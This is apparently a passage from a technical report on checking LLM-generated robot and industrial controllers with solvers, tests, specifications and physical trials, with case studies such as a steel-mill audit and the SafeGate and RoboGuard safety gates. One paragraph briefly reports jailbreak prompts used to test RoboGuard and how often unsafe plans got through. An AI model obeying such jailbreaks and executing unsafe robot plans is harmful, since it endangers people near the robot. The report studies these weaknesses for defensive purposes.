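A control program written by a language model is often a page or two of code with a few dozen branches. A solver can sometimes search all the branches in under a second, so proofs about generated programs are usually easier to find than proofs about neural networks. Ensuring that a proof applies to the program in use is harder, because the model may write a different program each time it is asked.

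### One program or every program

Suppose a language model writes a program that drives a delivery robot from a loading bay to a hospital ward. An engineer proves that the program never commands more than 1.2 m/s, freezes the file and installs it. Her proof applies to that version of the program until someone edits it. This is ordinary software verification, and it works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the program.

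If the robot sends each new instruction to the model and runs whatever comes back, the claim "this robot never commands more than 1.2 m/s" covers every program the model might write. Nobody can prove that claim by analysing the model, because the network is far larger than any verifier can handle and can in principle output any text. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) also reports that repeated attempts at the same task may yield controllers of very different quality. Proofs about the first hundred programs therefore don't guarantee anything about the next one.

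One solution is to check each program before it runs. Another is to put the limit where the program cannot change it, as with the speed limiter in the previous section. If the robot's only driving function replaces any requested speed v with the smaller of v and 1.2 m/s, no program can command a higher speed through that function. The proof takes one line and covers every program the model writes, but it assumes that programs cannot reach the motors any other way, so someone still has to block other access.

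Limits of this kind work for speed, force and forbidden areas. They can't ensure that the robot brings the right medicine to the right patient, because that depends on what the particular program does.

A third approach builds large programs from small proven ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a method that converts generated robot programs into automata, which are diagrams of a program's states and the possible steps between them. A model checker then checks every path through each diagram against the safety specification. The method also proves that combinations of verified programs meet the specification, under stated assumptions. A robot could then combine verified programs in new ways without a new proof each time, as long as those assumptions hold.

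### Qualifying the generator or checking its output

Aircraft makers faced a similar choice long before language models. They use code generators that translate diagrams of a control law into source code, and an error in the generator can introduce an error into the flight software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they can verify the generated code as if a person had written it, or they can qualify the generator under a companion standard, DO-330, and check its output less. Pothon explains in a guide to the standards that the generator needs no qualification if they verify its output.

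Qualification is expensive. DO-330 has five levels, and according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, the strictest requires testing close to that required for the most critical flight software. Qualification is also tied to a specific application, as *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) points out, so a team can't simply reuse it for the next aircraft.

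A language model probably could not be qualified under DO-330. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program verifier of that name, lists the standard's requirements, starting with a document that specifies the tool's intended behaviour and the limits of what it covers. For a conventional generator, this can be a list of diagram blocks and the code each one produces, which testers can work through, but a language model has no such list. DO-330 also requires strict control over which version developers use, and according to the survey, every release that changes a tool's capabilities may need qualifying again. A language model's supplier may release several such versions in a year.

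The remaining option is to check the output. DO-330 includes advice on using a qualified checker to verify the output of an unqualified generator, and Pothon calls this the typical approach for such generators. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an information paper on the standards, adds that the verification must be independent of the tool. Checking a program against a specification written by the same language model does not obviously meet that condition, as the next section discusses.

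DO-178C does not cover warehouse robots, but the same reasoning applies to them. A team that can't trust the generator has to rely on the checker, which can also be wrong.

### The steel mill that stopped rolling

The most detailed example of this kind of checking uses a simulated steel mill, so it is evidence about industrial control and only indirectly about robots. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote controllers for hot rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated slab thinner over as many as 25 passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

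The model, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed three strategies at a time, picked one and wrote it as a Python function. A physics simulator ran the function on eight scenarios and returned detailed scores, and the model tried again. Over 52 separate searches, the best program averaged 55.5 points, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand.

They then audited 174 generated programs by translating each one into constraints for Z3, a general-purpose solver. Z3 searched the stated input ranges for a violation, as in the stop-line example. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

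Three of the properties concerned safety. If r is the reduction in one pass, t the current thickness, T the target thickness and L the mill's limit for one pass, they are

r ≤ t − T,  r ≤ L,  r ≥ 0

Z3 proved that all 174 programs meet three requirements: the slab must never end up thinner than the target, the mill must never exceed its limit, and the reduction must never be negative.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator ensures the three properties whichever program is running. It gives every program a list of permitted reductions, none larger than L, 0.7t or t − T, and enforces the list before each pass. The proof relies on these limits, so the properties would also hold for a 175th program that nobody had audited. The driving function above limits every program's speed in the same way.

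**The stall.** The researchers next ran the programs on 42 scenarios outside the range used in the search, with thicker slabs, thinner targets and other changes. The program with the best score failed to finish 5 of them. In one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, and this is where it got stuck:

1. The slab reaches a thickness of 5.400015 mm, so 3.400015 mm remains to be removed.
2. Permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, and the largest on the list is 3.4 mm.
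3. The program has a finishing rule: if the remaining thickness is no more than the largest permitted reduction, remove all of it. Here the remainder is larger by 0.000015 mm, or 15 nanometres, so the rule does not apply.
4. The program falls back on a gentler rule, which removes a fraction 1 − e^(−0.1) of the thickness, or about 9.5%. That comes to 0.5 mm.
5. The simulator treats any reduction below 1 mm as an empty pass. The slab stays at 5.400015 mm, the program repeats the same calculation, and this continues until the passes run out.

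A reduction of 0.5 mm satisfies all three safety properties, as would a program that always chose zero. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from progress (or liveness) properties, which require that something good eventually happens. None of the audit's 11 specifications required progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest a rule that would have caught the fault: if at least 1 mm remains and the list permits a 1 mm pass, the program must remove at least 1 mm.

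The proofs did not cover this case, because they assumed targets between 5 and 15 mm, but the same fault occurs inside that range. With a target of 5 mm, the program correctly removes the last 2.0 mm from a slab of 7.00 mm. From a slab of 7.05 mm it removes only 0.7 mm, which again counts as an empty pass. The researchers describe the stall as a floating-point edge case, an effect of tiny rounding errors. Rounding explains the 15 nanometres in the first case, but the 0.05 mm gap in the second is far too big for a rounding error. The underlying mistake is that the program compares a thickness that can take any value with a list that goes up in tenths of a millimetre.

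The hand-written controller, which has three simple rules, finished 40 of the 42 scenarios, and the best generated program finished 37. A set of four generated programs finished 41 when all four were tried in the simulator on each scenario and the best result was kept. Another four, chosen from a different group of searches, finished all 42. This may be a sensible remedy for a mill with a good simulator and time to spare before each job, but a robot that has to act immediately can't always run simulations first.

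**Overloads.** On 81 more ordinary scenarios, the best generated program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, and the hand-written controller did so 4 times. The proofs did not rule this out because they limit the thickness the program removes, and the resulting force also depends on the physics of hot steel. Proving a force limit would require a model of the mill. The score penalised overloads without forbidding them, and the search found a program that produced better steel but overloaded the mill more often. Anyone told only that a solver had proved the program's safety properties would probably not expect more overloads than with the old controller.

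**False proofs.** The first version of the audit tool could not translate some of the Python code, and where this happened it kept using a variable's old value. For the best program, Z3 therefore checked a reduction that was always zero. A constant reduction satisfies the specification that a thicker slab never receive a smaller reduction, so the tool reported a proof. It reported false proofs of this kind for 63 programs.

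The best program violates that specification, since it removes 2.0 mm at 7.00 mm and 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The audit's 207 test inputs, nearly all random, also failed to expose the violation. After the researchers corrected the tool to treat anything it can't translate as unknown, it could no longer prove this property for any of the 174 programs. All 174 had also passed a second specification, about waiting times, because the tool was comparing a fixed formula with itself. The corrected tool proved that specification for 98 programs.

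The researchers found these faults by auditing the whole collection and, to their credit, published them. A team that audited only one program would have seen no faults. This is a good reason to give checkers the kind of scrutiny that DO-330 requires, even where no regulator asks for it.

### What "verified" means in studies of robots and vehicles

Many studies of generated robot code call a program verified once it has passed a set of tests. Tripathi and colleagues took this approach with a simulated robot that must cross a two-dimensional map without hitting anything. One language model writes the controller, a test suite runs it, and a second model uses the failure reports to repair the code or rewrite the instructions. They ran the process five times for each of five models, with a limit of 20 rounds.

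| Model writing the controller | Runs that passed on the first attempt | Round by which all five runs had passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 of 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 of 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 |

Repair clearly helps, although five runs are too few to rank the models. A program that passes after 15 rounds of repair against the same tests is partly fitted to those tests, so the final check should use tests that were not used in the repairs.

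Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, took some precautions against this problem. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write an adaptive cruise control function in C++. They recommend hiding the details of failed unit tests from the model so that it can't tailor the code to them, and they randomised the behaviour of the car ahead in simulation. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass the checks that came before simulation, about half of them on unit tests. In the simulator, all three finished programs followed the car ahead at roughly 10 m and braked within the limit of 5 m/s².

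Kirchner and Knoll tested their C++ programs but leave mathematical proof to future work. People can read the code, which makes a proof easier to attempt. The neural network in the previous section does the same job, and four verifiers proved it safe for a small range of starting conditions. The two projects used different specifications, though. At 50 km/h, the rule for the network would require a gap of about 29 m, while the C++ programs aimed for 10 m.

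A third study combines a solver with a real robot arm. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, gave the arm household tasks in which it lacked some of the facts it needed, such as whether a drawer was locked. A language model writes a specification of the task and a program, and Z3 checks that the two agree. The system then takes each step of the program in turn and calculates

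confidence = plausibility × feasibility

Plausibility is a second language model's estimate of whether the step will work. Feasibility is 1 if a conventional planning program finds that the step is possible given what the robot has observed so far, and 0 otherwise. If the confidence is too low, the system writes a short exploratory program, such as one that tries the drawer. The system checks this program in the same way, runs it, and revises the original program.

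With some facts missing, the arm completed 57.5% of its tasks. Code as Policies, an earlier method that runs generated code without these checks, completed 10.6%. The number of irreversible actions, which can make a task impossible to finish, fell from 53 to 7.

The solver seems to account for only a small part of the improvement. In simulation, Code as Policies with only a solver check added succeeded on tasks that involved moving objects 25%, 30% and 10% of the time at three levels of missing information, exactly the same as without the solver. The full system succeeded 70%, 75% and 65% of the time. A solver can show that a program agrees with its specification, but if neither includes the fact that the drawer is locked, the robot has to discover it by investigating. In this report's terms, most of the improvement came from validation.

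Even with all the facts available, the real arm completed only 68.8% of its tasks. It did worst on tasks involving a light switch, succeeding 20% of the time, mainly because it could not press the switch accurately enough. The check on the program assumes that "press the switch" works whenever its conditions hold, so physical trials are needed to measure how often it actually works.

### Checking programs while the robot runs

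If a robot runs programs as soon as a model writes them, it has to wait for each check to finish. The check may take less time than writing the program. The steel audit took a twentieth of a second for a short program. *ModuLoop* (2026), which describes a system that writes and debugs control code, reports that generating complete code with a language model causes a noticeable delay that can limit a robot's responsiveness.

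A more awkward problem is that any checker will sometimes fail to give an answer, because no algorithm can settle every question about the behaviour of every possible program. During development, an engineer can examine the program by hand. While the robot runs, the only safe default is to refuse the program, which can rule out many programs. If the steel mill had run only programs proved to meet every specification, it would have rejected all 174.

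Simple rules avoid this problem because they always give an answer. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, let a language model steer a mobile robot with three commands, which are move, turn and stop. Before each move of distance d, the system measures the distance l(θ) to the nearest obstacle with a laser scanner, in every direction θ within an angle r of straight ahead. It allows the move only if

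l(θ) − |d| ≥ m for every θ between −r and r

where m is a safety margin. With the nearest obstacle 2 m away and a margin of 0.3 m, the longest permitted move is 1.7 m. The rule applies to any command from any model, so it supports a claim about the whole generator.

Like the braking rule, this rule also assumes that nobody is walking towards the robot, though a person can cover more than the margin during a single move. It can also miss obstacles if the angle r is too small. A table leg half a metre ahead and 20 cm to one side is 22 degrees off centre, so if r is 15 degrees, the rule ignores it and a robot half a metre wide hits it. Zhang and colleagues treat turning as inherently safe, which is reasonable for a round robot but wrong for one carrying a plank, because the plank can hit things as the robot turns.

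SafeGate, a more elaborate system, checks the user's command as well as the robot's plan. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe six stages:

1. A language model lists the hazards of the command, given the scene, the user and the robot's abilities.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that states how to prevent it.
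3. Fixed rules accept the command, reject it, or defer it. The system defers if, for example, it is told to bring someone a bottle and doesn't know what is in it.
4. For an accepted command, the templates become a contract. It contains conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that must stop the robot.
5. A planner writes a plan, and the system uses Z3 to check every step of it against the contract.
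6. A monitor checks the contract again as the robot carries out the plan, and halts the robot if anything violates it.

The researchers tested the first three stages on 230 written tasks, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 safe and the rest ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each command directly and two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against safety constraints.

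| System | Unsafe tasks accepted | Safe tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |

SafeGate has the best result in both columns. The second column is needed because a gate that rejected every task would also accept no unsafe ones. SafeGate looks weaker on the ambiguous tasks, where it deferred only 28%, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

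The benchmark tests whether a language model and a set of templates can recognise a dangerous request. None of its figures concern proofs, because it did not include the fifth stage, where Z3 is first used. The researchers report their physical robot experiments only in qualitative terms. If the first stage misses a hazard, the contract will omit it, and Z3 will correctly prove that the plan satisfies an incomplete contract.

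SafeGate's developers also wrote both the templates and the benchmark, and results of this kind can vary greatly between tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an evaluation in which RoboGuard's own developers tested it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3%. In a household simulator, however, Obi and colleagues found that RoboGuard accepted 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. The two results are consistent because RoboGuard works from rules written in advance, and many of the hazards in the second test came from missing information or from what would happen after the task, which those rules did not cover.

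The monitor in the sixth stage checks the contract before and after each action but not during it, which is a problem for fast robots. If the action "drive to the bedroom" takes four seconds at 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 6 m between checks. A condition such as "stay 1 m away from people" could fail and hold again before the next check. A separate controller, running many times a second, would have to enforce that condition.

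## Whether generated specifications and tests match the requirement

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may misstate the requirement. The same language model often writes a generated controller's program, specification and tests, so if it misreads the requirement, all three can contain the same error.

Suppose a hospital requires its delivery robot to stay at least 1 m away from people. The robot is round and half a metre wide. A language model interprets the requirement as a distance from the robot's centre, where the laser scanner sits. It writes a program that keeps the centre at least 1 m away, a specification that requires this, and tests that check it. The program is proved to meet the specification and passes every test, but the robot's edge can come as close as 75 cm to a patient. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the specification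 and tests with the hospital's requirement.

A specification is faithful if it permits exactly the behaviour that the requirement permits. In this example the specification is consistent with the program but not faithful.

### Proving almost nothing

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list. The function's specification needs a postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the function finishes. A faithful postcondition would require the result to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger.

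In one version of the example, the model defines a good postcondition in a separate file but never attaches it to the function. The verifier then has nothing to prove about the result, so it accepts the function no matter what the function returns.

In another version, the model attaches a postcondition that requires only a result of at least 0. The verifier then accepts a function that always returns 0, although the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Unless the task excludes negative numbers, the verifier would also reject the correct function, because the largest of −3 and −1 is −1, which is below 0.

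Vempaty and colleagues measured how often proofs are unrelated to a separate specification by repeating another group's method with Claude Opus 4.7. The model wrote programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for the 164 short problems in the standard HumanEval benchmark. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

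For the other 94.7%, Dafny proved that the programs finish and are well formed, but not that they return the right results. The example program in the model's instructions had no postcondition either, and the model probably copied its form.

The 1.9% figure is easy to misuse because, as Vempaty and colleagues caution, a specification with a missing reference is not necessarily empty. A function that doubles a number x can carry the postcondition "result = 2x", which is complete but fails their check, while a named condition that is always true passes it. Most of the programs also worked, with 92.6% of the attempts passing HumanEval's own tests and 77.4% passing a stricter set. At least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs therefore failed the stricter set, and the verifier's verdict did not distinguish them from the rest.

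The same researchers built a system that rejects any program whose proof is not tied to a separate specification. It produced 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 1,545 on another, of which 11.48% and 14.82%, respectively, failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but so are errors in translating Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves. The study does not separate these causes.

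A more direct check turns each postcondition into runnable code and tries it on right and wrong answers. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 had specifications that also passed this check and the related ones. The steel-mill specifications had a similar gap, because a stalled program could satisfy them.

### Specifications that copy the bug

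Verification is most useful when the program is wrong, because a faithful specification should then make the proof fail. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Each language model received the requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

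| Model | Correct programs verified (of 500) | Wrong programs verified (of 903) | Wrong programs given a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 222 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 235 (26%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 219 (24%) |

These counts show that a successful proof is useful evidence that a program is correct, but much weaker evidence than most people would expect from the word "proof". With GPT-5.4-mini, 14.6% of correct programs passed and so did 9.2% of wrong ones. If an engineer thinks beforehand that a program is as likely to be right as wrong, a pass should raise her confidence that it is right from 50% to only 61%. With GPT-5.5, the two rates are 25.2% and 3.7%, and a pass should raise her confidence to 87%.

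HoarePrompt, which uses no formal proof, did better. It asks a language model to reason through the code in ordinary language and judge whether the code meets the requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a pass would raise the same engineer's confidence to 93%.

Some wrong programs passed because the specification was too weak to expose the bug. More often, for all three models, the specification described the faulty program's behavior instead of the required behavior. This was the case for 27 of the 33 wrong programs that passed with GPT-5.5.

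A specification that copies the code is also easier to prove. One contest problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step and asks for the number of cells at size n. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only this program, it repeated the formula as the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition. This specification was arguably more faithful, but the verifier could not prove it. Across all three models, the verifier proved 341 of 1,500 specifications written from correct code alone, and 277 of those written from the code and the requirement together. A team that judges a model by how many of its specifications verify would probably reward copying.

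Wang and colleagues also tried asking for the expected behaviour before showing the code, then repairing the specification with feedback from the verifier. For wrong programs, this raised the overall share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%. The repair rounds helped two of the models, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after them.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, so the models might do better with it on. They judged faithfulness mainly by running test cases, which left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, so the true share that are faithful may be higher than 26%. The programs were contest solutions averaging 33 lines, and none controlled a machine. Contest problems also state their requirements in unusual detail, and a requirement such as "don't crowd the patients" would be harder to formalise.

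Other researchers have found much better specifications when the code was correct. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of the conditions that models wrote for 303 C functions kept the intended behaviour, although only 31.4% of the functions verified. The models received a description of the intended behaviour, sometimes already in formal notation. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), models received 110 working Dafny programs with comments and tests, and 96.4% of the specifications they wrote were logically equivalent to an expert's. A year earlier, the best model tested in *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the tasks.

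Whether the code was correct probably explains much of the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results. A model that relies on the code writes a good specification when the code is correct, but otherwise copies its faults into the specification. Nobody knows before verification whether the code is correct.

Faria and colleagues describe a practical way to catch some of these errors by testing the specification itself. When Dafny checks a test, it uses only the function's specification and ignores the code inside. One of their functions searches a list for a number and returns its position, or −1 if the number is absent. A generated postcondition also allowed results below −1. The code satisfied this postcondition, but the tests failed because it was too weak to prove the expected answers.

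A specification can also be too strict. Another attempt required the search to return the first matching position, although the requirement allowed any match. To detect such errors, the researchers added claims that the verifier should be unable to prove, such as "searching for 3 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 always returns the first position". If the proof succeeds, the specification is too strict. Only four of the 110 specifications differed logically from the expert versions, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four when such claims were added.

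The same technique would expose the mistake about the robot's centre. Someone at the hospital writes down a case where the robot's centre is 1.1 m from a patient, so its edge is 85 cm away, and marks it as too close. The generated specification allows this position, so the contradiction shows up before the robot moves. The technique works only if the person who marks the case knows what the hospital meant.

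### Tests written from the rules

Writing a test requires knowing the right answer. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much this knowledge matters. Two Claude models wrote 48 short Python functions from brief requests that left some edge cases unstated, and 30 of the functions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code. Its instructions differed between conditions, but the number of tests was the same in all except one, which had twice as many.

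| What the test writer received | Wrong functions caught (of 30) |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, and an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| The request, and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request and the full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the specification as a list of rules, with one test per rule | 30 |

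Nearly all the gain came from the specification's content. The list format added three more catches, because a writer working from a paragraph can overlook a rule.

One of the functions limits a number to a range, as a robot program might do with a requested speed. The specification requires an error if the lower limit is above the upper one. Six faulty versions omitted this check. Tests written without the rules, but with the instruction about edge cases, caught the omission in two of them, while tests written from the rules caught it in all six.

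The rules also prevented false alarms on three trickier tasks. Tests written without the rules wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests written from the rules. In an automatic repair loop, a false alarm may lead the model to change correct code to satisfy a mistaken test.

Errors in the rules carry over into these tests. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 wrong functions, down from 30. When they instead added false rules that described the buggy behaviour as correct, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rules remained, but 15 of the 87 tests now checked for the wrong behaviour. People had written the original rules, and rules that a model derived from the request alone gave only part of the benefit because they mostly repeated the request.

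The researchers designed these tasks around missing edge cases, which favours their method. They found a similar gap on functions taken from two widely used software libraries, where tests with rules caught 90% of the bugs and tests without them caught 40%. On tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no errors in 45 attempts, so better tests could not have helped. Most robot programs fail in ways that neither kind of task covers, such as a gripper slipping.

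### Several checks with one mistake

A team might try to avoid shared errors by giving the tests to one or more other models. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson examined the same question with human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million inputs. The average program failed on about 0.07% of them, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The students' errors were not independent even though they had worked separately, partly because some inputs were hard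 for everyone.

Language models also tend to make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used mostly multiple-choice questions, so the 60% figure does not transfer directly to robot code.

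Haeri and Ghelichi found the same thing in generated tests. One task was to convert a spreadsheet column number into letters. Three separately generated test suites all expected an error for column 0, but the correct function returns an empty string. In another experiment, eight combined suites written without the rules caught far fewer bugs than a single suite written from the rules.

Some arithmetic shows how much correlation weakens a second check. Suppose each of two models misreads a requirement with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The probability that both misread it is

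P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model is wrong 10% of the time (p = 10%) and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both are wrong 1% of the time. If ρ = 0.375, both are wrong 4.4% of the time, so the second model removes about 56% of the first model's errors instead of 90%.

Adding more models may help almost not at all. For example, if every model misreads the same 4% of requirements, and each independently misreads 6.25% of the rest, then each model is wrong on 10% of requirements and any two have the correlation of 0.375 used above.

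| Models that must all misread the requirement | Independent errors | With the shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% |

However many models the team adds, the rate never falls below 4%. (These are invented numbers, and they count every joint misreading as an undetected error. Two models that misread a requirement differently would often disagree, and the tests would then fail.)

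Using a different model as the checker nominally meets the aviation guidance's condition of independent verification, but the table suggests that using another source of information is more useful. For the hospital robot, a single tape measurement from the robot's edge to a person would answer a question that ten more models might all get wrong.

### An error rate for generated code

Conformal methods aim to quantify the remaining doubt. They set a threshold based on how often a procedure failed on earlier tasks with known answers, as the section on sampled runs explains. They usually output a set of answers that contains a right one with a stated probability. A list of every plausible program would be far too long, so *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier method and represents the set by a partial program. The pieces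 of code where the model's uncertainty was highest are removed, and the set consists of every program that can be made by filling the gaps.

Their system, RisCoSet, uses a statistical framework called Learn Then Test. The user chooses a tolerated failure rate α and a probability δ that the guarantee itself is wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each of n calibration tasks, sample extra programs from the model and keep those that pass the task's tests as correct answers.
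2. Choose a limit λ on the total uncertainty of a program, measured by adding up −log(probability) over its pieces. Remove as few pieces as possible to get under the limit.
3. Count the tasks, k, for which no correct answer fits the partial program that is left.
4. Calculate p = e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k), where e is about 2.718 and Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent tasks that each fail with probability α. A small p is evidence that the true failure rate is no higher than α.
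5. Repeat this for other limits, with a correction for testing several, and use the largest λ that passes.

The result satisfies

P(true failure rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability concerns the luck of the calibration sample. Take 100 calibration tasks, with α and δ both at 10%, and a procedure that tests the limits in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. Each limit passes if p is at most 0.1. With four failures, p is 2.718 × 0.0237 = 0.064, so the limit passes. With five, p is 0.157 and it does not. The method therefore has to observe a failure rate of 4% or less before it can promise 10%. The factor e makes it more cautious than it needs to be for simple counts of success and failure. Without that factor, five failures would also pass.

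The earlier method required the sets to shrink steadily as the threshold tightened, and it allowed for only one correct program per task. Learn Then Test needs neither restriction. At a tolerated failure rate of 15%, RisCoSet removed up to 24.5% less code than the earlier method. On average, its sets in the experiments contained a correct program at least as often as guaranteed.

The guarantee is only that some way of filling the gaps would make the generated program correct, so even a blank program satisfies it. In one experiment on short Python problems, with a target of 85.5%, Xu and colleagues had to remove an average of 71.8% of the code. A robot can't run the remaining code, but a reviewer could use the gaps to decide where to look first.

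Learn Then Test can also control other error rates, such as the share of wrong programs among those that pass every automatic check, which might be more useful for a robot. Any such rate applies only to tasks drawn from the same source as the calibration tasks, so a rate calibrated on coding exercises would not hold for hospital errands. The rate also depends on how people decide which calibration programs are correct. RisCoSet uses tests for this, and if those tests measure distance from the robot's centre, a program that drives too close to patients counts as correct.

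## Physical trials and what their numbers support

Engineers have to run the robot and count failures to learn how often a gripper slips or a wheel skids on a wet floor. They cannot get these rates by checking the program against its specification. People often draw stronger conclusions from the counts than the number of trials supports.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a robot completes n trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

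(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

A robot with a failure rate above the bound would pass every trial less than 5% of the time. The table also gives the bound when exactly one trial fails.

| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Ten perfect trials are compatible with a robot that fails one time in four. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, engineers need 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if one trial fails. At three minutes per trial, including reset time, 2,995 trials take 150 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take a single robot 17 years of continuous testing, so such claims have to draw on other evidence, such as simulation or years of operation.

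The test can also reject robots that meet the claim. A robot that fails on average once in 3,000 trials has a third of the failure rate the claim allows, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 28,000 trials.

If a team responds to a single failure by running 1,745 more trials and using the figure of 4,740, it raises the risk of wrongly passing the robot. A robot with a true failure rate of one in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing the first test and a further 2.6% chance of passing the extended one, so the total risk of error is 7.6%. If the team repairs the fault instead, the controller is a new version, and the earlier trials may no longer count.

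### Intervals around a success rate

When several trials fail, researchers usually report the success rate with a 95% interval. Different methods of calculating this interval give visibly different results when there are few trials.

| Successes | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 23% to 77% |
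| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |

(The exact interval for ten successes allows a failure rate of 31%, not 26%, because a two-sided interval reserves 2.5% for errors at each end.)

The exact interval excludes a success rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, or of one at least as low, would be below 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it tends to be wider than necessary.

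The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation. With an observed success rate q and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which describes a system for generating robot control policies, lists the exact interval for every possible result of ten trials. Wilson intervals are narrower and contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some rates. After 300 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound on the failure rate is 0.89%, compared with 0.99% for the exact bound. A robot with a true failure rate just above 0.89% would still complete 300 trials without a failure nearly 7% of the time, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow, so the exact method is the safer choice for a safety claim.

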